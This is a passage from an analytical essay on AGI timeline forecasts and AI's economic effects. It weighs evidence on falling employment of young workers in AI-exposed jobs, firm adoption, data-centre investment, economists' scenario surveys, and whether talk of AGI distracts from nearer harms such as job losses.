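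The idea that forecasters protect their promises from being checked fits some of the predictions in earlier sections. Kurzweil has kept his 2045 date while changing what the Singularity means, and Huang declared AGI achieved by choosing a standard that current systems could meet. The idea fits the most detailed short-timeline forecasts poorly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues define their milestones, attach probabilities to them and publish dates only a year or two away, all of which makes their forecasts easier to check.

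Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that a missed date does little harm because forecasters simply announce another. That is partly true, but the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later and published its reasons. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper also relies on statements by AGI's promoters, which can show what they promised but not how much less investors would have paid without the promise.

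### Does a motive discredit a forecast?

Some critics go further and treat the motive as a reason to dismiss the forecast. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the case for existential risk from AI serves mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of technology companies, and calls that risk a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble. But a bubble would show only that investors had paid too much. Many people ruined by the crash in internet shares in 2000 were right that the internet would change the economy.

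A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. One useful check is whether people without a financial interest make the same forecast.

Many people with no AI product to sell have also given early dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030, long before anyone could buy shares in an AGI company. Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2032 for a general AI system. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, so his forecasts were probably not advertising for the company.

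These examples show that an early date can be sincere, but Good's missed deadline shows that a sincere prediction can still be wrong. The outsiders also aren't fully independent of the companies. They read the companies' announcements, and the AI Futures Project's move to 2027 in November rested largely on information from inside Anthropic. If the companies' test scores and staff surveys are too flattering, an honest outsider who relies on them will be wrong in the same direction.

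The comparison also suggests that company leaders exaggerate somewhat. Their dates of 2026 to 2029 are mostly earlier than the outsiders' medians, though the definitions differ, and Todd found their recent forecasts slightly too optimistic. It is reasonable to discount their forecasts somewhat, but their motives alone don't justify replacing a forecast of 2028 with 2060.

People on the other side have motives too. An academic who has argued for years that neural networks can't reason has a reputation to protect, and an organisation that campaigns against technology companies has a reason to think their claims are inflated. Some safety researchers would lose funding and influence if AGI turned out to be a century away. Nearly every forecaster has some motive, so a motive alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a forecast.

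A simpler explanation for some of the attention is that the date may matter. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will spend most of a decade training for a career that might last until the 2070s. AGI in 2028 could change the value of that training before she finishes it, while AGI in 2060 would come near the end of her working life. The date matters in the same way to someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage or planning a power station that takes ten years to build. How much it should worry the student depends on the diffusion gap, the time between AI being able to do a job and doing it. If hospitals take 20 years to adopt AGI, the year her hospital starts using it will affect her career more than the year it is invented.

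## What is AI already doing to jobs, firms and investment?

AI's clearest economic effect so far is on investment, because technology companies publish what they spend on data centres. Its effects on output and profits are harder to find, and economists disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to get a job.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from three Stanford economists. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The economists first published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later with data up to June 2026.

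Their comparison works like this:

1. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.
2. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could take on, using ratings made with GPT-4, and divide them into five groups.
3. They count the workers aged 22 to 25 in each group and compare the number with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.
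4. They repeat the count for older workers. A slump that hits a whole occupation should affect these workers too.

Between 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now have about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

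The 19% is a shortfall relative to less exposed jobs, not the share of workers who were laid off. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. AI had therefore not caused mass job losses at these firms by the middle of 2026.

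The gap has widened to 19%, from 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation, so comparing them with 19% exaggerates the change.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but showed no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use it to help them work. One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge people can write down, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers have also learned things on the job, such as how to calm an angry client. The economists call this explanation suggestive and say that none of their figures is an estimate of what AI caused.

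### Is AI the cause?

Critics have offered several other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Others blame remote work. Jobs exposed to AI also tend to need a degree, so anything that hurts graduates could look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in each respect. The table covers firms that ADP has served since 2018 and shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

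| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not fit the rate rises of 2022. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked.

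Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap, and the 8.0 points left after all three adjustments could be due to chance. But it's unclear whether to adjust for education, because the data can't show why graduates are struggling. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, their troubles are partly an effect of AI, and the adjustment wrongly removes that effect. The unadjusted figure wrongly attributes their troubles to AI if the cause is something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

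#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) put more weight on remote work in *The Broken Ladder*. New graduates learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire new graduates. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI exposure and lower employment was much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

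OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) gives two more pieces of evidence for this view. The Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

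When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used profiles that people write about themselves and defined junior workers by role.

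Deming's point about timing is harder to dismiss. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, which reversed the pandemic rise, were over by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. But Employ America, a policy research group, notes that just 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, so AI can hardly explain much of the gap that had opened by then. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accepted in a February follow-up that meaningful effects of AI may have begun as late as 2024.

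#### National and foreign data

The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the government's large American Community Survey, the most exposed jobs lagged the least exposed by about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the true figure could be zero. The payroll records show a 13-point gap for the same period. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers gaining in exposed jobs. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Young people may also have found similar work at firms outside ADP's sample, which has few very small businesses.

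Graduate unemployment gives little support to the idea of a sudden shock. Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in September 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees do less AI-exposed work, so the institute doubts that AI is the main cause. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because someone who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter isn't unemployed, even though she has lost the start of the career she trained for.

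The most informative study outside the United States is from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) could see which employers had adopted generative AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that they found a similar decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's own firm used AI. If AI were replacing these workers, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't.

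This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but it has weaknesses. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it *expects* to use AI next year, or because a competitor already does. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing faster than others, which would hide any cuts. Researchers have found that hiring of young workers has fallen in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The decline is therefore fairly well established, at least among larger firms. AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody has measured how much.

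### What firms have gained so far

The Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses is the main official measure of how many use AI. Its first result, in September 2023, was 3.7%. That survey asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and the bureau later changed the question to cover any business function, such as accounting or marketing. On the new question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Comparing 3.7% with 22% would exaggerate the growth, because some firms would have answered no to the first question and yes to the second without changing how they used AI.

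Even the 22% is hard to interpret. The survey counts firms, so a two-person shop has the same weight as a bank. A firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight also counts as using AI. Surveys of workers give much higher figures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that nearly half of American workers use AI. Many of them presumably use it at firms that would report not using AI.

Large companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own estimates, and the flat share could hide larger gains at firms that were already benefiting, because it doesn't measure the size of each firm's gain.

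Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, so faster coding makes those steps the bottleneck. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary.

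Experiments on single tasks often look more impressive. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that in a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI matched the performance of whole teams without it on real product problems. Even a real gain like this can barely affect a company's profits if product design is a small part of its work, or if competition forces it to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices. Some economists, including Brynjolfsson, argue that AI has begun to raise national productivity, but others dispute it.

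### Data centres, electricity and who bears the risk

Investment has grown much faster than measured benefits. Karger and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025. For 2026, the same companies excluding Oracle planned to spend about $725 billion, up 77% on their 2025 total, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That equals about 2.4% of America's GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI.

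If the $725 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year, the equipment must bring in roughly $190 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts ten years, the figure is about $118 billion. Each later year of spending adds a similar amount. OpenAI and Anthropic together had yearly revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, before costs. The comparison shows that the big technology companies are counting on rapid growth. It doesn't prove that they are overspending, because they also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising. A chip bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete long before 2050, so AGI arriving that late would not help investors recover the money spent on it.

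If returns on AI investment disappoint, shareholders lose first. They already seem aware of this, since Alphabet's share price fell in July 2026 after the company raised its spending plan again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported. Anyone with a pension invested in the American stock market shares the risk. Lenders lose only if a borrower can't repay, which is less likely for Microsoft than for a young company that borrows to build data centres and has one or two big customers. Chipmakers would lose orders, and Nvidia now gets more than 90% of its revenue from data centres.

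Electricity customers could also end up paying, even if they haven't invested in AI. AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024, according to the estimate Karger and colleagues use, and the median economist in their survey expects 4% by 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about 0.2% of the country's electricity. If a utility builds a power station for such a site and the site closes early, the utility's other customers may have to cover the cost, unless the site's owner has signed a contract to pay regardless.

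### Three views of AI and work

Tawil sorts predictions about AI and jobs into three loose camps.

- **The alarmed** expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar workers within roughly a decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known example. He has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.
- **The patient** expect change to take several decades. They include Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology.
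- **The excited** expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Some of them, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about. Others, such as the economist David Autor, think it could happen but depends on how society uses AI.

People who are alarmed about AI and those who are more patient disagree mainly about how soon it will be able to do real jobs and how readily firms will adopt it. Each side can cite a test. On GDPval, a set of work tasks that take professionals about seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than people's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects lasting several days, the best AI system in March 2026 completed 4.17% to a professional standard. Longer projects give AI more chances to make a mistake that ruins the rest of the work, which could explain much of the difference.

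Both results are from the spring of 2026, before much stronger models came out. Tawil also supported the patient view by citing AI's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, but scores have since risen sharply. The patient camp's arguments about reliability have held up better. For example, somebody still has to check all 100 invoices if an AI gets 99 of them right and nobody knows which one is wrong.

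People who are alarmed by AI and people who are excited about it often agree that it will improve quickly, but disagree about what people will do when work becomes cheaper. Suppose AI halves the hours a law firm needs to write a contract, and the price falls. The firm will need 25% fewer hours of work if customers buy 50% more contracts, but 50% more hours if they buy three times as many.

Higher productivity has reduced employment in some cases and raised it in others. Farming lost jobs because productivity grew faster than demand for food. Finnish firms that bought industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is close to limitless. In the software study, programmers released more software but downloads did not rise in proportion, which is a reason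 to doubt his view about code. That was an early result, though, and new products can take years to find customers.

The excited also expect people to use the money they save to buy things they want from other people, such as therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. The alarmed reply that a laid-off accountant may not be able to become a therapist, and that AI may learn the new jobs too. Who is right depends partly on how fast the change happens. An economy can absorb it over thirty years, but not over three, by hiring fewer young accountants and letting the older ones retire.

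### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues tried to separate the pace of AI from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
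- **Moderate:** It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** It surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do research in months or days that now takes years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms have adopted it. The rapid scenario would satisfy many definitions of AGI. The table gives the economists' median forecasts, except in the first row, which shows the average chance they gave each scenario. The last column shows what they expect overall. The 2050 labour-force figure for moderate progress comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

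| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

In the rapid scenario, machines that outdo people at most things would add only about one percentage point to growth. Growth would still be below its 1951–1973 average of about 4%. The economists expect such a small effect mainly because new technologies take decades to spread. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

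The effect on work is larger than the unemployment rate suggests, because that rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. About 62% of American adults currently have a job or are looking for one. By 2050, that share would be 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. With about 270 million American adults, the difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

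The other groups expect a similar pattern, though AI specialists forecast much faster growth if AI advances rapidly.

| | GDP growth a year, 2045–2049: overall | If rapid | Labour force, 2050: overall | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

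These medians come with wide uncertainty. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gives a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s will be below 1% a year and the same chance that it will be above 7%. The median economist also gives a one in ten chance that less than 45.5% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050, which would be lower than any rate in modern American records.

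#### How much disagreement remains once the pace of AI is fixed?

Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts differ even when they assume the same rate of AI progress, and differ more when that progress is rapid. For growth up to 2030, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 2.2% under slow progress and from 2.9% to 4.5% under rapid progress. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

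Karger and colleagues also split the variation in the surveyed economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth *within* a given AI scenario, and just 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. About 98% of the disagreement between economists therefore remains when they assume the same pace of AI progress. For forecasts of the size of the labour force in 2050, more than 99% remains.

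An invented example shows how the share can be so high. Two economists both expect growth of 3.4% if AI advances rapidly and 2.4% if it doesn't. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%, so their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.7%. Two others agree exactly about AI, but one expects growth of 2% whatever happens and the other expects 3%, so their forecasts are five times as far apart.

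The 98% figure probably overstates the case against Cunningham. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about the economy. The rapid scenario is also very broad. If one economist imagines AI that only just qualifies and another imagines superintelligence, their different growth forecasts would reflect different ideas about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because most of the written explanations described similar kinds of AI.

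A later survey supports them. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave rapid progress a higher chance than respondents in the earlier survey had, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same. Few people in either survey expected the explosive growth of around 30% a year that some writers on AGI predict. Cunningham may still be right that much of the disagreement between those writers and a typical economist is about what AI will be able to do.

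## Does talk of AGI timelines draw attention away from nearer economic effects?

Some critics of the AGI debate think it makes problems like the hiring slump among young workers harder to solve, because people who could be working on them are arguing about 2027 instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. The public, the press, researchers and lawmakers can attend to only so many things.
2. Forecasts of AGI take up some of that attention.
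3. AI's nearer effects, such as those on jobs and wages, therefore get less of it.
4. Policy on those nearer effects is worse as a result.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. People might spend time on AGI that they would otherwise have spent on tax reform or football. The AGI debate might even increase interest in AI's effects on work, if people who read about superintelligence go on to read about layoffs.

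The answer could also differ by group. Voters can worry about many issues at once, but a foundation has a fixed budget and a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings each week. So even if voters still care about jobs, lawmakers may not have time to address them. In the press counts described earlier, far more articles mentioned economic harm than existential threats. Coverage of AGI therefore probably hasn't crowded jobs out of the news, though nobody knows how many articles about jobs there would have been without it.

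### From doomsday to AGI dates

The argument became prominent in 2023. At the end of May, leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June the scientific journal Nature replied with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other people are left out. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

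Nature was right that fear of a powerful technology can start a race to own it, and members of Congress now talk about AGI as such a race. But many of the people who warn of extinction want more regulation, so their warnings could as easily strengthen the case for it. Moreover, the editorial was about extinction and had little to do with when AGI might arrive.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* restated the argument in December 2025 and listed job losses among the present harms that governments should deal with first. It argued that 60 years without any sign of AI improving itself gave reason to doubt that a catastrophe was near. METR's findings at Anthropic eleven months later weaken that reasoning, because they suggest AI has begun to speed up AI research.

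Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, object to the idea of an arrival date for AGI. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and changed world politics at once. They expect people to disagree about whether a given system is AGI, and they expect its economic effects to take decades to appear. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give a business or a government nothing to act on.

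Narayanan and Kapoor use OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so laboratory tests of the AI could not settle the question. They would like policymakers to stop "fixating on AGI" and help firms and public bodies use AI well, including the AI that already exists. They apply the same reasoning to the race with China. If the benefits take decades to spread, a country whose models are a few months behind could still benefit more by adopting them better.

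The essay makes a good case that the day someone declares AGI matters little, but it doesn't show the same for the pace of improvement. A hospital deciding what to automate over the next ten years would still like to know what AI will be able to do in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, which they think is unlikely but possible, and they want early warning systems for it. They point out that it could happen before AGI or long after it, so a forecast of AGI would be a poor warning.

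### Why build a tool that AGI will replace?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, worries about the kinds of AI that companies choose to build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two tools for repairing aircraft. One gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them, and its makers hope to replace that worker with a robot. The other helps trained mechanics by analyzing their photographs and test results, suggesting what to check next, and generating practice cases. Both might keep planes flying, but the first reduces the value of a mechanic's training while the second increases it.

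The three economists think companies invest too little in tools of the second kind, partly because of belief in AGI. For example, a hypothetical firm could spend $10 million to build an assistant for electricians that would then earn $2 million a year. If the firm expects AGI to make the assistant obsolete after three years of sales, it won't build it, because it would earn only $6 million and lose $4 million overall. With twenty years of sales, the assistant would earn $40 million. If the firm is wrong about early AGI, electricians go without a tool that could have helped them for decades.

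This version of the argument is about timelines, but it doesn't require anyone to be distracted. The firm may have thought carefully about electricians and concluded that helping them wouldn't be profitable.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also blame what they call an ideology. They think computer scientists treat building a machine that surpasses people at everything as their field's highest goal, and that this influences what companies and funding agencies pay for. At an MIT event, Acemoglu called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI", according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*.

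It is unclear how much difference this makes. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimate exists of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they doubt that the expectation of AGI is the only reason for it. They also point out that managers may automate to weaken a union or to avoid sharing profits with workers who are hard to replace, that software companies already know how to sell automation, and that the American tax code taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to do the same work. These reasons would remain even if nobody talked about AGI, as would the savings from replacing call-centre staff.

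Many of their remedies would also work no matter when AGI arrives. In the United States, government insurance programmes pay for 43% of health spending, so officials could favour tools that help nurses take on more difficult work. Such influence can be powerful. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for keeping electronic records, the share that kept them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

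In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Acemoglu's broader complaint about the public debate, that people "escalate everything, because that gets attention". He was criticising both those who are sure that AI will be good for everyone and those who deny that it can do anything useful. The article also describes anxiety about AI, alongside opposition to data centres, as a major issue in the 2026 American election campaign, so voters were evidently paying attention to at least one of AI's nearer effects.

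### What five headlines do to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on the public in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about one subject:

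- AI as a threat to humanity's existence
- AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation
- AI's benefits

The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions.

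The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the correction, three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by luck even if all 69 were false.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
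|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
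| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though only one of those rises is clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

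The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that fits the distraction argument. Its p-value only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it deserves more weight than the headline finding suggests. But the effect disappeared in June, when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment with a larger American sample. Only the May experiment had British participants, so the effect could be confined to Britain, though chance is a simpler explanation.

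#### What the experiments leave open

The experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines, because even the participants who read none had just been through a year of extinction warnings in the news. If the warnings of 2023 had already made everyone care less about bias and job losses, the effect would have been the same in all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Three years of weekly front-page stories about AGI might also have effects that a single sitting could not reproduce.

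Rating scales are also a weak test of the argument that attention is scarce, because a participant can rate every harm nine out of ten. A minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose which harm to address.

Hoes and Gilardi tested stories about extinction, not forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which could affect readers differently. Someone who reads that AGI will arrive in 2028 may worry *more* about her job, or she may decide that retraining is pointless. The second reaction resembles that of Acemoglu's firm, and asking people how harmful AI is might not reveal it.

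The participants in these experiments were members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as humanlike, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Hoes describes her result cautiously, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

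### Which warnings move people to act

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about which messages about AI would be most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

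Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and his co-authors are campaigners as well as researchers. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI's risks, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise people. They take extinction seriously and say that warnings about it moved them to act. They wanted to know how to reach everyone else, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though they did choose the wording of every message. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme, and because each theme had only three messages, a single sentence could have done the same to others.

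The method also ranks messages only against each other. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 still had to pick some as the least compelling, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than calling a senator's office.

Even so, the test makes it hard to believe that talk of AGI has stopped the public from thinking about jobs. Almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, Americans who had to choose between jobs and extinction mostly chose jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment, but that AI itself ranked low among the problems people thought important, below war, climate change and unemployment.

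Their focus groups suggest another reason this concern has had little political effect. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who thinks this way is unlikely to write to her representative about AI and jobs, even if she hears little about AGI.

### Searches, grants and summits after 2023

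Attention to the risk of extinction from AI rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, which makes that period a natural check on the distraction argument. Google searches suggest that the rise did not reduce interest in the researchers and campaigners who work on present harms. Search interest in AI ethics organisations and in well-known critics such as Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini was generally as high during and after that spring as before it. Several of these critics gained Twitter followers faster than they had previously.

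A simple statistical model of the search data, meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, shows no clear effect in either direction for most topics. Extra interest in extinction went with somewhat *more* interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and with less interest in copyright. Employment was not among the topics, and copyright was the closest to an economic issue because it affects what writers and artists earn. However, searches for copyright rose strongly over the year, so any loss to extinction was smaller than the gains from elsewhere. The model also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

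Grants for work on AI's present harms also grew after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Such grants can take months to arrange, so any damage from the warnings might not have shown by August. These figures also don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, and they don't cover money for research on jobs.

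Which risks get researched may depend more on other factors than on talk of AGI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors consider overlooked, suggests that companies and academics concentrate on risks that the law already covers, that affect profits, and that are easy to identify. Hate speech meets these conditions better than deskilling, one of the paper's topics, in which people slowly lose abilities because they let AI do the work. The paper offers these conditions as possible causes that still need testing, but they would explain why a slow economic harm gets little research even without AGI forecasts.

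The best example supporting the argument that talk of AGI diverts attention comes from how governments spend their time. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, with four roundtables on risks. Three were about subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they thought other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do deal with these problems.

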